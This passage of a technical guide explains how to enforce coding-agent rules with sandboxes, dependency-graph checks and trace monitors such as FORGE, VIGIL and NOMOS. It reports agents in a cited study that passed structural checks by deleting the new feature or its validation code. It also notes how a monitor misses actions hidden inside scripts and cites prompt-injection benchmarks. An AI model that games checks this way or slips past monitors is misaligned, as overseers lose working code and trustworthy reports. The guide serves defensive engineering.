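- no changes by the agent to the harness's own configuration, including its hooks, wherever those files are.

OpenAI applies some of these limits to its own use of Codex. It requires a sandbox and describes a network policy that allows expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In Joshi's harness, its sandbox adds only tens of milliseconds to each command.

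A sandbox may not cover everything the agent does. According to a guide from the University of Vermont, the file limits in Claude Code's sandbox apply to shell commands and the processes they start, but not to the built-in tool for reading files. Permission rules cover that tool. A team that wants to keep the agent away from a file should set both sandbox limits and permission rules.

Withholding credentials is simpler still. Suppose the booking application's instructions forbid changes to the production database. If the agent's computer has no password for that database and no other route to it, the agent can't change it, however it interprets the rule. The agent can use a separate test database instead, as Replit arranged after the 2025 deletion. NVIDIA recommends giving individual secrets to the tools that need them but not to the agent. Joshi's harness removes environment variables with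 secret-sounding names from every command.

NVIDIA writes that such limits should make command-level blocks redundant except as a second line of defence. This is true of the risks NVIDIA has in mind, such as stolen data, but not of project conventions. pnpm needs to write to the project's folder and download packages from the same public registry as npm, so a sandbox that permits `pnpm add` will normally permit `npm install` too. The Magpie documentation makes the same point about public comments, which an agent may post using access it legitimately has. In the booking application, R1 needs a hook or a shim, and protecting the production database requires a sandbox and keeping the password from the agent.

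## Checking module structure with a dependency graph

R3, "UI code must not import from the database layer", is about how files relate to each other, so the checks on commands that enforce R1 can't enforce it. A check for R3 can use a dependency graph, in which each module is a node and each import is an arrow from the importing module to the imported one. In the booking application, every TypeScript file is a module. The same graph can be used to check other structural rules, such as a ban on modules that import each other.

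### From import statements to arrows

To build the graph, a program finds the import statements in each file and then works out which file each one refers to. For example, `src/ui/calendar.ts` might begin with this line:

```typescript
import { book } from "../services/booking";
```

The parser extracts the text `../services/booking`. The program follows that path from `src/ui` to `src/services/booking.ts` and adds an arrow from the calendar to the booking service.

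Finding imports and matching them to files both depend on the language. Sharma's ContextCov finds imports with Python's own parser for Python, Tree-sitter queries for JavaScript and TypeScript, and text patterns for Go, whose imports usually sit together in one block. Matching an import to a file varies even more. TypeScript code often gives a path relative to the current file, while a Go import of the project's own code begins with the name in the `go.mod` settings file. Java and C# imports name a package or namespace, which doesn't always match a folder. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, used an import checker that handles eleven language families.

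Mistakes in the second step can hide violations. Many TypeScript projects define short aliases, such as `@db/client` for `src/db/client.ts`. A program that doesn't read the alias settings will treat `@db/client` as an outside package, and a check for R3 will miss the forbidden import. The program should therefore list every import it can't match to a project file or a known package.

### Dependencies that imports don't show

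Some dependencies never appear as an import with a fixed path. JavaScript can load a file while the application is running:

```typescript
const store = await import(`../${layer}/client`);
```

The value of `layer` is unknown until the line runs, so a parser can find the call but can't always determine which file it loads.

Dependency injection also hides dependencies, because a module receives the objects it needs when the application starts instead of importing them. The calendar could query the database through a `store` object it receives this way, even though `calendar.ts` imports nothing from `src/db`. The startup file that creates `store` and passes it to the calendar imports both layers, so it may need an exemption from R3.

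Two modules can also depend on each other through data. If the booking service writes to a database table that a reporting module reads, renaming a column can break the reports even though neither module imports the other. A message queue, which passes messages between parts of an application, creates the same kind of dependency. The storage keys in R5 are another example, because the notification panel needs only the right text string to read the calendar's settings.

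Checkers can miss even ordinary dependencies. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten checkers found an average of 77% of the dependencies in test code. When they examined 40 rules that their own checker had reported as intact, they found that it had missed violations of five.

### Layers, cycles and placement

A layering check assigns each module a rank and reports any module that imports a higher-ranked one. In the booking application, `src/db` could have rank 1, `src/services` rank 2 and `src/ui` rank 3. The check would flag a database file that imports a date formatter from the UI.

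However, it wouldn't enforce R3, because an import from the UI to the database goes from rank 3 to rank 1. A stricter version also forbids skipping a rank, so r(a) − r(b) has to be 0 or 1. That catches R3 violations but also stops the UI from importing harmless shared code at the lowest rank. It's simpler to enforce R3 by forbidding only imports from `src/ui` to `src/db`.

A cycle check looks for modules that depend on each other, directly or through other modules. In graph terms, it looks for strongly connected components, the largest groups in which every module can reach every other by following arrows. Any component with more than one module contains a cycle. Developers avoid cycles because one module in a cycle is hard to test or change without the others.

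Tarjan's algorithm finds all the components in one search of the graph. It numbers modules in the order it reaches them and keeps each one on a list until it has assigned it to a component. For each module, it tracks the lowest number among the modules on the list that it has found the module can reach, including itself. If this ends up being the module's own number, that module and everything after it on the list form a component, and the algorithm removes them from the list. The algorithm visits each module and each import once, so its running time grows linearly with their total number.

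Whether a dependency graph contains a cycle can depend on what counts as a module. Suppose `ui/calendar` imports `services/booking`, and `services/reminders` imports `ui/dates`. These imports create a cycle between the folders `ui` and `services`, but not between any of the files. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a study of Java projects, counts cycles between packages, which are closer to folders than to files.

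A placement check allows files only in listed directories. Sharma's example comes from the `workbench` directory of VS Code. In outline:

```python
ALLOWED = {"browser", "services", "contrib", "api"}

def misplaced(path):
    parts = path.split("/")
    return parts[:3] == ["src", "vs", "workbench"] and parts[3] not in ALLOWED
```

The check correctly flags `src/vs/workbench/myNewUtility.ts`, which isn't in any subfolder. But it would also flag every file in `workbench/common`, a real VS Code folder that isn't on the list. VS Code's instruction file only describes what the four listed folders contain, but the generated check prohibits any others. Running the check on the existing code would reveal the mistake immediately.

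A placement check also can't determine which of the permitted folders a file belongs in. Sharma writes that a general utility for file paths belongs in VS Code's foundation layer, `base`, but the check would accept it in `workbench/services`.

### Three readings of R3

Suppose the booking application has six modules with these imports:

```
ui/calendar       → services/booking
ui/notifications  → services/rooms
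services/booking  → services/rooms
services/booking  → db/bookings
services/rooms    → db/client
db/bookings       → db/client
```

If R3 forbids only direct imports, this code complies, because no arrow goes from `ui` to `db`. If R3 also forbids indirect imports, both UI modules break it. The calendar reaches `db/bookings` through the booking service, and the notification panel reaches `db/client` through the rooms service.

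Under the second reading, almost any layered application would break the rule, since the service layer exists to fetch data for the screens. An agent could comply only by removing a feature or redesigning the application, for example with dependency injection.

The second reading still makes sense if, for example, the team wrote R3 to keep database code out of the browser. A bundler, the program that packages code for the browser, follows imports from file to file, so an indirect import can matter as much as a direct one. Under this reading, the UI would have to contact the services over the network, and the import graph wouldn't show that connection.

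The direct reading has a loophole. An agent could create `shared/data.ts`, have it re-export everything in `db/client`, and import that file from the calendar. A third reading closes this loophole by forbidding any path from the UI to the database that avoids the services:

| Chain of imports | Direct imports only | Any path | Paths that avoid services |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ui/calendar` → `db/client` | Broken | Broken | Broken |
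| `ui/calendar` → `services/booking` → `db/bookings` | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| `ui/calendar` → `shared/data` → `db/client` | Kept | Broken | Broken |

To check the third reading, a program removes the service modules from the graph and searches for database modules that the UI can still reach. With NetworkX, the Python graph library that ContextCov uses, this takes a few lines:

```python
import networkx as nx

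def check_r3(graph):
    rest = graph.subgraph(
        [m for m in graph if not m.startswith("src/services/")])
    return [(a, b)
            for a in rest if a.startswith("src/ui/")
            for b in nx.descendants(rest, a) if b.startswith("src/db/")]
```

This version still misses a file inside `src/services` that re-exports the database client unchanged.

The team also has to decide whether the check should count TypeScript's type-only imports, which the compiler removes before the application runs. These imports can't query the database, but they make the UI depend on the database's definitions. Ghimire and Damian's checker ignores them.

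The original wording leaves these points unclear, so the author should rewrite R3 before anyone generates the check. One possible version is "Files in `src/ui` must not import from `src/db`, directly or through files outside `src/services`. Type-only imports are allowed." If the author only cares about direct imports, the team may not need a graph, because ESLint's `no-restricted-imports` rule can check them one file at a time.

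### From hand-written models to derived rules

In the 1990s, Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan developed reflexion models, which compare a program's planned structure with its actual structure. A developer draws the intended modules and the dependencies between them, then maps the source files to those modules. A tool extracts the actual dependencies from the code and compares them with the plan. It reports convergences, which appear in both the plan and the code; divergences, which appear only in the code; and absences, which appear only in the plan.

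In the booking application, an import from the UI to the database would be a divergence. If the plan showed the booking service using an email module it never imports, that would be an absence. Either nobody has built the link, or it runs through something like a message queue. A check that only looks for forbidden imports can't detect absences.

Newer tools run such comparisons as part of a project's tests. In ArchUnit, developers write rules for Java code as ordinary tests, and in import-linter they list rules for Python imports in a settings file. ArchUnit's usual rule for packages covers only direct dependencies, while import-linter's rule for forbidden imports also covers indirect imports unless the developer turns this off.

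People have to write these rules by hand, and many teams don't. Sharma's main argument for deriving them from instruction files is that developers already write those files. The risk is a faulty translation. Ghimire and Damian had Claude Opus 5.5 turn sentences from instruction files into structured rules listing the folders covered, the forbidden targets and any exemptions. Of 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule, only 176 were checkable. Some of the others named parts of the system that didn't correspond to any folder.

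The checkable sentences gave 184 rules, and the import checker reported that 51 of them were already broken on the day someone wrote them. Human reviewers confirmed only 33 of those. In 15 cases, the structured rule didn't match the sentence or left out a stated exception. At least one structured rule reversed the direction of the dependency. A careless check of a rule like "protocol modules do not depend on each other" would also flag a module for importing its own files.

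Translation errors were much rarer among the rules that appeared to hold. Ghimire and Damian reviewed 80 of these and found that only two structured versions failed to express the whole sentence. So when a new structural check reports violations in existing code, a person should compare the check with the original sentence before anyone repairs the code.

### Rules that existing code already breaks

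The 33 confirmed cases amount to 18% of the rules. In 26 of them, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. Some rules described a change in progress. For example, one project told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because the project was removing it, and the code still had 132 MUI imports.

A check that blocked every commit until these imports were gone would stop all work on the project. Like the check for R2, this one should report only new violations:

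```python
new = forbidden_imports(after) - forbidden_imports(before)
```

If an agent renames a file, this comparison counts the file's old imports as new. Ghimire and Damian avoided this by following renames and ignoring any added import that the same commit removed elsewhere. The team should also mark the rule as a goal in AGENTS.md, because otherwise the agent gets a rule that the surrounding code contradicts.

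### OpenAI's layered codebase

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the use of structural checks on an internal product that Codex built over five months, starting from an empty repository. The code reached about a million lines, and the engineers, three at first and later seven, wrote none of it by hand.

The project divides each business area into fixed layers, in the order Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI. Features that several areas share, such as login, enter through a single interface called Providers. Custom linters and structural tests, which Codex also wrote, enforce the permitted dependencies. The linters' error messages tell the agent how to fix a violation as soon as it breaks a rule. Lopopolo writes that teams usually postpone such a strict structure until they have hundreds of engineers, but that a team using agents needs it early.

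Lopopolo's description also shows how easily prose can mislead a program that generates checks. Lopopolo writes that code may depend only "forward" through the layers, from Types to UI. Read literally, this would let Types import UI and stop UI from importing any layer before it. Lopopolo almost certainly means the reverse, that UI may use the layers before it. Lopopolo also doesn't specify whether UI may import Repo directly, which is close to the question R3 raises.

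The account is weak evidence that the checks work, because it comes from the company that sells Codex and describes one project with no comparison. It reports that Codex copied poor patterns already in the repository, and engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they handed the task to scheduled agents. Lopopolo says OpenAI doesn't yet know how the structure will hold up over several years.

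### Whether agents erode the structure

Architectural erosion is the gradual divergence of a system's code from its intended structure. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that agents accelerate it by making locally correct changes without considering the wider design. Measurements of this effect so far are mixed.

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* counted cycles and three other structural faults in Java projects that adopted agents. According to Ghimire and Damian, it found no change in their number. But these faults are only a proxy for architectural erosion. As the Java study notes, measuring erosion properly requires a statement of the intended architecture, which researchers don't have for large numbers of open-source projects. Ghimire and Damian also cite research in which code written by agents over long series of changes eroded faster than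 human code.

Instruction files state part of the intended architecture, and Ghimire and Damian used them to compare commits with and without a visible sign of an agent. They found confirmed new violations in 5 of the 1,728 commits with a sign (0.29%) and 9 of the 5,752 without one (0.16%). The difference could be due to chance, since only 14 commits had new violations, and some of the commits without a sign probably involved agents too. The low rates suggest that a structural check that ignored old violations would rarely interrupt an agent.

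### Repairs that delete the feature

When a check reports a violation, the agent can satisfy the check in the wrong way. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in changes to ten open-source projects and had three models repair them. In some runs, the agent reviewed the change by itself. In others, a commercial checker called CodeAssure gave it the location of each defect and the goal of the repair.

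Nine of the changes broke an architecture rule, such as a ban on imports from the data layer to a web page's code. This group also included some process rules, such as a requirement to add a test with each new command. Each model made 45 attempts with and 45 without the findings:

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 | 41 |
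| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 | 45 |

The table suggests that agents can usually repair a structural violation once they have a program's report of where it is. It doesn't show that this checker is better than others, because Wynter's company makes the checker and the agents given its findings also had a more specific task. The counts include repairs whether or not the resulting code compiles, and some repairs in other parts of the study didn't compile.

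Working alone, Fable removed the new feature in 24 of its 45 attempts. Deleting a new file also deletes its forbidden imports, so a check of the graph alone would pass the result. CodeAssure has a separate check for deleted files. With that check turned off, Fable removed the feature in 17 of 125 attempts across all types of defect, compared with none when it was on.

Agents also found a way around that check. In two Python changes that broke a layering rule, some agents kept the file but deleted the validation code that needed the forbidden import. The graph was then correct, but the application no longer checked its input.

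For R3, the error message should therefore state what has to survive the repair:

```
src/ui/calendar.ts:3 imports src/db/client.ts, which R3 forbids.
Move the query into src/services and call it from the calendar.
The calendar must still show the same bookings.
```

A test that opens the calendar and looks for a known booking can confirm that the feature still works. The dependency check should also list every forbidden import at once. In one of Wynter's cases, the checker reported only one of four broken function calls, and Haiku usually fixed that one and stopped.

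## Rules about the order of actions

A check for R4, "Run the tests before committing", needs a trace, which is the ordered record of an agent's actions and their results. The `git commit` command and the files it records can't show whether the agent ran the tests first.

### A monitor with one flag

The check doesn't have to store the whole trace. For R4, it only has to keep one fact up to date: whether the tests have passed since the last edit. A passing test run switches this flag on, any edit switches it off, and the check allows a commit only while the flag is on. A program that follows an agent's actions like this is a monitor. This one is a state machine with two states:

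```python
class TestsBeforeCommit:
    tested = False

    def before(self, action):
        if action.kind == "commit" and not self.tested:
            return "block"
        return "allow"

    def after(self, action):
        if action.kind == "edit":
            self.tested = False
        if action.kind == "test":
            self.tested = (action.exit_code == 0)
```

A hook or shim calls `before` when the agent requests an action and `after` when the action has finished. An exit code of 0 means that the command succeeded. Suppose an agent repairs the booking service and then adjusts the calendar:

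| Step | Action | Verdict | Flag afterwards |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit `src/services/booking.ts` | Allow | Off |
| 2 | `pnpm test`, one test fails | Allow | Off |
| 3 | Edit `src/services/booking.ts` | Allow | Off |
| 4 | `pnpm test`, all tests pass | Allow | On |
| 5 | Edit `src/ui/calendar.ts` | Allow | Off |
| 6 | `git commit` | Block | Off |
| 7 | `pnpm test`, all tests pass | Allow | On |
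| 8 | `git commit` | Allow | On |

The monitor blocks the commit at step 6 because the agent has changed the calendar since the tests passed at step 4.

This monitor is stricter than the wording of R4, which requires only that the agent run the tests. The monitor also requires that they pass and that the run come after the last edit. The author probably meant both, but some developers commit a failing test on purpose before writing the code that makes it pass, and the monitor would stop them. Before anyone installs the check, the author should state in AGENTS.md whether such commits are allowed.

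The state machine is simple, but recognising the events is harder. An agent can change files with the harness's editing tool, but also with `sed -i`, `pnpm add` or `git checkout`. A monitor that counts only the editing tool would leave the flag on after changes made by these commands. A more reliable monitor hashes the project's files when the tests pass and again at the commit, then compares the two hashes. This detects changes however they are made, although it has to ignore files that the tests write, such as coverage reports.

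Test runs cause similar trouble. `pnpm test rooms.test.ts` may run a single file, and `pnpm test || true` exits with 0 even if every test fails, so the monitor should accept only the exact command for the full test suite. If the agent combines the steps in one line, such as `pnpm test && git commit`, a hook receives the line before either program has started and blocks it. Shims for `pnpm` and `git` receive the two commands in turn, so they can handle this line correctly.

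A commit can also differ from the code that passed the tests. Git records only the files the agent has staged, so the tests can pass with a new file on disk that the commit leaves out. A strict monitor would also require that no source file has unstaged changes.

### Safety properties and Schneider's result

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) established what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a run and stop it. Such a monitor can enforce safety properties that a security automaton can recognise, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *VIGIL*. A security automaton is a state machine that reads actions one at a time and halts the run when the next action has no permitted transition. The R4 monitor is a small example, except that it refuses the forbidden action and lets the agent continue instead of halting the run.

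A safety property is a rule whose violations each happen at a definite point in a trace and that no later action can repair once it is broken. The agent breaks R4 when it makes an untested commit, and running the tests a minute later doesn't undo the violation. A monitor can therefore enforce R4 by refusing the commit when the agent requests it, without predicting what the agent will do next.

Other rules require the agent to do something eventually. Suppose the booking application had the rule "If you change the database tables, update the documentation". When the agent changes a table, it hasn't broken the rule yet, because it may still update the documentation. No single action breaks the rule, so a monitor can't enforce it by refusing an action while the agent is working.

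A coding agent's run does end, however, so when the model sends its final message, the harness can run a check and reject the message if any duty is still open. This finishing gate turns a duty to do something eventually into a duty to do it before finishing, which is a safety property. VIGIL, a monitor for skills (packages of instructions and scripts that agents load for particular jobs), similarly checks prohibitions and preconditions before each action and open duties when the run ends.

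A finishing gate can't make the agent do the work, and an agent that crashes or runs out of budget never reaches it. The gate should also hand over to a person after a few rejections, or the agent could keep trying to finish forever.

Waiting until the end to run a check can also make repairs harder. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE. One rule in the paper requires a security scan before the agent publishes its code. A second rule blocks further edits once the agent has more than 1,000 lines of unscanned changes, so the agent learns about a fault before building much on top of it. The limit of 1,000 is a guess for the demonstration, and Palumbo and colleagues say larger projects would need a different one.

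### Returning the missing action

A check can sometimes work out exactly what the agent still has to do. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, describe a harness for voice assistants in cars that does this. One of its rules says that an assistant that turns on the air conditioning must also close any window that is more than 20% open. In simplified form, the executable rule is:

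```
when:    set_air_conditioning
read:    get_vehicle_window_positions
match:   window_*_position > 20
remedy:  open_close_window(<matched window>, 0)
```

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is 100% open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The model drafts a turn that only switches on the air conditioning. Before anything runs, the harness compares the readings with the rule and returns two exact calls, one to close each front window, which the model can copy into its next draft.

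The harness also simulates the draft's effects. If the draft switched on the air conditioning and opened every window to 50%, the harness would require the assistant to close all four, even though two of them currently comply. Once the draft includes the closing calls, the simulated windows are at 0% and the harness requires no further calls.

The same idea works for R4 because the missing action is always the same command, so a refusal can include `pnpm test` in full. For the documentation rule, a program could name the changed table but could not write the new text.

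### R4 in two formal languages

The monitor for R4 takes a dozen lines of code, but a project with thirty rules about order would need thirty such programs. FORGE and VIGIL each use one engine instead and express every rule in a formal language.

FORGE uses Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Adapted from one of FORGE's own rules, R4 could be:

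```
Covered(e) :- Edit(e), PassingTest(t), DependsOn(t, e).
Deny(a)    :- Commit(a), Edit(e), not Covered(e).
```

An edit is covered if a passing test run depends on it, and FORGE denies a commit if any edit isn't covered. At step 6 of the trace, no test run depends on the calendar edit from step 5, so FORGE denies the commit.

`DependsOn` comes from a graph of events. Each message from a model depends on everything in the conversation that the model received, and each tool result depends on the message that requested it. When several agents work at once, one event can follow another in the log without depending on it. For example, if one agent edits the calendar while another tests a separate copy of the project, the log may list the test run after the edit, but the graph has no path between them.

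Palumbo and colleagues call unnecessary links in this graph conservative because they may cause more blocking. That is right for a rule that forbids sending secret data, where a link counts against the agent, but in R4 a link counts in the agent's favour, so an unnecessary one may let a violation pass. If the agent edits the calendar code and then runs only the booking service's tests, the graph links that run to the edit, although the run never loaded the calendar code. An R4 rule would therefore also have to compare the tested files with the edited ones.

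VIGIL offers six templates for common rules about order. Two of them look suitable for R4:

```
prec(commit, passing test)
until(edit, passing test, commit)
```

The `prec` template requires a passing test run before every commit. The `until` template requires a passing test run *t* between every edit *e* and any later commit *c*, so that *e* < *t* < *c*.

At step 6, `prec` would allow the commit because of the test run at step 4. The `until` version would block it because no test run passed between steps 5 and 6. "Run the tests before committing" sounds like `prec`, so a person or a model could easily choose the wrong template. The two versions would give the same result in most simple sessions, and the mistake would appear only when an agent edited the code between its last test run and the commit.

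VIGIL's patterns can also share a variable, so a team with several packages in one repository could require the agent to test the same package it is about to publish, rather than just any package.

### Translating the prose

The systems covered here can all use a language model to turn written policies into formal rules. This is convenient but unreliable. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when an agent moved a single appointment.

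*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) translates a policy into rules by running a model over it five times and keeping the rules that most runs agree on. The model has to choose conditions, such as "the user has confirmed", from a list that people wrote in advance. A simple program then repairs or rejects rules that can't work with the available tools. It found such faults in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline's policy and 7 of 53 for a shop's.

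One faulty rule came from an instruction to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model applied it to every tool, including the two that look up the customer's identity, so no conversation could get past the first step. Similarly, an R4 check that blocked every command until the tests had passed would also block `pnpm test`. NOMOS repairs such a rule by exempting any tool that can satisfy its condition.

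This test examines rules one at a time, so two rules can each pass and still block each other, for example if one requires running tests before installing packages and the other requires the reverse.

A rule can also work mechanically but have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS turned this into a ban on sending requests while a bill *was* overdue, the reverse of the policy. The rule passed every structural test. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

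*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes each policy as a Python function. The system lists the ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible interpretation.

The systems also differ in how much they rely on a model once the agent is working:

| System | What a model does in advance | What runs when the agent acts |
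|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Translates prose into Datalog, unless a person writes the rules | A Datalog engine |
| VIGIL | Fills in the templates | A solver, which tests whether the trace contradicts the rule |
| NOMOS | Proposes rules from a fixed list of conditions | A short program with no model call |
| VeriGuard | Writes a function, its conditions and its tests | A model extracts the function's inputs, then the function decides |
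| In-car harness | Translates the policy into rules, some of them executable | The rule engine, 25 other program checks and a model that reviews uncertain findings |

VIGIL's model may use only actions and arguments that occur in the run, so in the experiments it translated the policy separately for each trace. Each translation took about 4 seconds, compared with 0.27 seconds for the check itself. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for reuse.

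FORGE's Datalog rules can also call a model, but the verdict is then only as reliable as the model's answer.

### What is proved and what is trusted

VeriGuard comes closest to a mathematical proof. Along with each function, a model writes preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that whenever the preconditions hold, the function's result satisfies the postconditions. For R4, the function and its postcondition might be:

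```python
def may_commit(tests_passed, edited_since):
    # postcondition: result == tests_passed
    return tests_passed
```

Nagini could prove this function correct, but the function would still allow the commit at step 6. The model left `edited_since` out of both the code and the postcondition, so they match each other but not R4. The proof shows only that the code meets the formal rule, and doesn't check whether that rule matches the meaning of the prose. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the conditions.

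Even a correct function can give the wrong result if its inputs are wrong. VeriGuard uses a model to extract these inputs from the agent's data at run time. If the agent writes "All tests pass" without running any, that model might set `tests_passed` to true. NOMOS avoids this by accepting facts only from tool results and the user's messages. The R4 monitor avoids it by reading the exit code.

The other guarantees have similar limits:

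| System | What it establishes | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | An action that the rules deny never runs | That FORGE intercepts every action, that its record of events is right, and that the rules match the prose |
| VIGIL | The verdict is correct for the formal rule and the recorded trace | That the trace is complete and the translation is right |
| NOMOS | No single rule has one of the listed structural faults | That the conditions mean what the policy means, and that the rules work together |
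| VeriGuard | The function meets its formal conditions | That the conditions are right and the model extracts the correct inputs |
| In-car harness | The same rule and the same estimated state always produce the same missing actions | That the translation and the simulation are right, and that the model makes the correction |

FORGE's guarantee, which is argued from its design, is that every denied action stays blocked as long as all actions pass through the monitor and the facts it receives are true. A commit inside a script that the monitor fails to intercept would break the first condition, and an unrecorded edit would break the second.

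VIGIL missed a violation for a similar reason. A script wrote an archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between. The trace recorded only that the agent had run the script, not the order of the steps inside it.

The in-car harness offers the weakest guarantee. It limits the number of revisions, and if the draft still has definite faults after the last one, it sends the draft back to the model once more. In the published algorithm, the harness then releases the result without checking it again.

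For a single rule like R4, a team may be better off writing the monitor by hand. A developer can read a dozen lines and test them on a few traces, while any of these systems adds a translation that someone has to review. The larger systems become worth using when a project has many rules about order, or rules that depend on data passing between several agents.

### Measured results

The closest test of a rule like R4 is a FORGE demonstration with GitHub Copilot in VS Code. The agent had to pass security scans after its last edit before it could run `git push`, which publishes commits. It added a search function that let attackers insert their own database commands. The unit tests passed, but FORGE blocked the push because no scan had covered the edit. The agent then ran the scan, which found the flaw, and it fixed and published the code. The demonstration shows that the mechanism can work,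 but it is one scripted case with no comparison.

FORGE and NOMOS both report larger trials on τ²-Bench, a simulated customer-service test with long written policies for an airline and a shop. In both trials, the agents also had the policy in their prompts. FORGE raised the average share of successful attempts from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's airline result fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. FORGE typically took less than a millisecond to check an action.

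Yu and colleagues measured violations directly, using a separate set of handwritten rules to score the runs. The table covers actions that changed a booking, an order or other stored data:

| | Airline without NOMOS | Airline with NOMOS | Shop without NOMOS | Shop with NOMOS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Actions that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
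| Successful attempts | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline agents made only a third as many changes with NOMOS, but their success rate didn't fall, which suggests that NOMOS didn't simply stop them from working. Chance could explain the differences in success rate in this table, but not the drop in violations.

Stricter rules can reduce success on ordinary tasks much more. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, one set of FORGE rules reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%.

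VIGIL's main test used 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. It found 69 of the 72 and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 80. A model judge that received the whole trace found 48, and two systems that examine one action at a time found 34 and 40. This is good evidence that checking rules about order requires the history of earlier actions. False alarms would matter more in normal use, where violations are rarer. If only 5% of runs broke a rule and VIGIL's error rates stayed the same, about two in three of its alarms would be wrong. In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of VIGIL's 44 alarms.

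VeriGuard's results give little evidence about the value of its proofs. VeriGuard reduced successful attacks to 0% on a security benchmark, but so did a simple guardrail that asked a model whether each action was allowed. Agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard than with the guardrail (63.3% compared with 40.2% when using Gemini 2.5 Flash). When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, successful attacks fell to 0% before they added the proof step.

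The in-car harness had the smallest gain for the extra tokens and time it used. On 30 tasks with three attempts each, the assistant succeeded on all three attempts for 53.3% of tasks, one task more than the organisers' baseline (50.0%). It succeeded at least once on 80.0% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for the baseline. But each attempt used more than four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), and each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2. Bouchekir and colleagues attribute the inconsistency between attempts to the model, which writes a different draft each time, and to parts of the policy that have no executable rule.

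## Rules about meaning that syntax cannot settle

R5, "Do not use another component's storage keys", is hard to check because no program can work out everything that code will do when it runs, some relevant facts aren't in the code, and people disagree about what some of the rule's words cover. Each problem has a different remedy, so a team should find out which problem it has before asking a language model to judge the rule.

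### What no program can decide

A property of behaviour depends on what a program does when it runs. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't affect the query for R2, which only tests whether a file's text contains a call to a member named `then`.

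Whether code ever reads the calendar's settings is a property of behaviour. Suppose someone has a perfect checker for it, and take any function `mystery` that doesn't use the browser's storage itself:

```typescript
mystery();
localStorage.getItem("calendar.view");
```

`localStorage` is the browser's store of named text values. The second line runs only if `mystery` finishes, so the perfect checker would also reveal whether any such function finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. If one could, a programmer could write a function that runs that program on the function itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would always be wrong. The perfect checker therefore can't exist, and similar arguments rule out perfect checkers for other properties of behaviour.

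According to slides from the National Technical University of Athens, a perfect analyser misses no errors, raises no false alarms and always gives an answer. A check on behaviour cannot meet all three requirements. Møller and Schwartzbach write in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software generally has to involve approximation.

An approximation is most useful when it errs in only one direction. Course slides from Brown University give the example of an analysis that answers either "definitely halts" or "might halt", so a developer can always rely on the first answer. Type systems use the same approach. TypeScript's compiler rejects this line:

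```typescript
const seats: number = isOpen() ? 12 : "none";
```

If `isOpen` always returns true, the line would never cause a problem, but the compiler doesn't check for that. It rejects some harmless code to catch a large class of real mistakes. Most developers consider this a good tradeoff, even though TypeScript has loopholes, such as the type `any`.

Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. A query can still check most storage calls in the booking application, because they contain the key as a plain string. A monitor that intercepts storage calls while the application runs gets the exact key each time, but it can't detect a violation in code that didn't run.

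### Facts that aren't in the code

Some checks fail because the file they examine doesn't contain enough information. The line `connect(process.env.DATABASE_URL)` connects to a database whose address comes from an environment variable. Nothing in the file shows whether this is the test database or the production one, so analyzing the file more thoroughly wouldn't help. The check needs the variable's value on the computer where the code will run.

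A person's intent is harder to supply. VS Code's instruction file, the source of R5, forbids using another component's storage keys "only to make changes to that component", so the original rule depends on the purpose of the code. In Sharma's example, an agent needs to save user preferences between sessions. Another component already stores related settings, so the agent reads and writes that component's keys directly. A tool that backs up all of a user's settings might contain very similar lines, and nobody would object to them.

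Sharma's sample warning for this case quotes the rule without the words about making changes, so the check is stricter than the original rule. R5 also omits those words. A team could instead require a comment explaining each use of another component's key, but a program can only confirm that the comment exists, not that it is true.

### Words without an agreed meaning

Two developers can have all the facts and still disagree about how a rule applies. If the calendar has a date picker in its own file, one might call it a separate component and the other might not. "Storage key" is also unclear. Sharma's sample warning concerns `terminal.integrated.fontSize`, the name of a user setting in VS Code, and the published excerpt of the instruction file doesn't specify whether settings count as storage keys.

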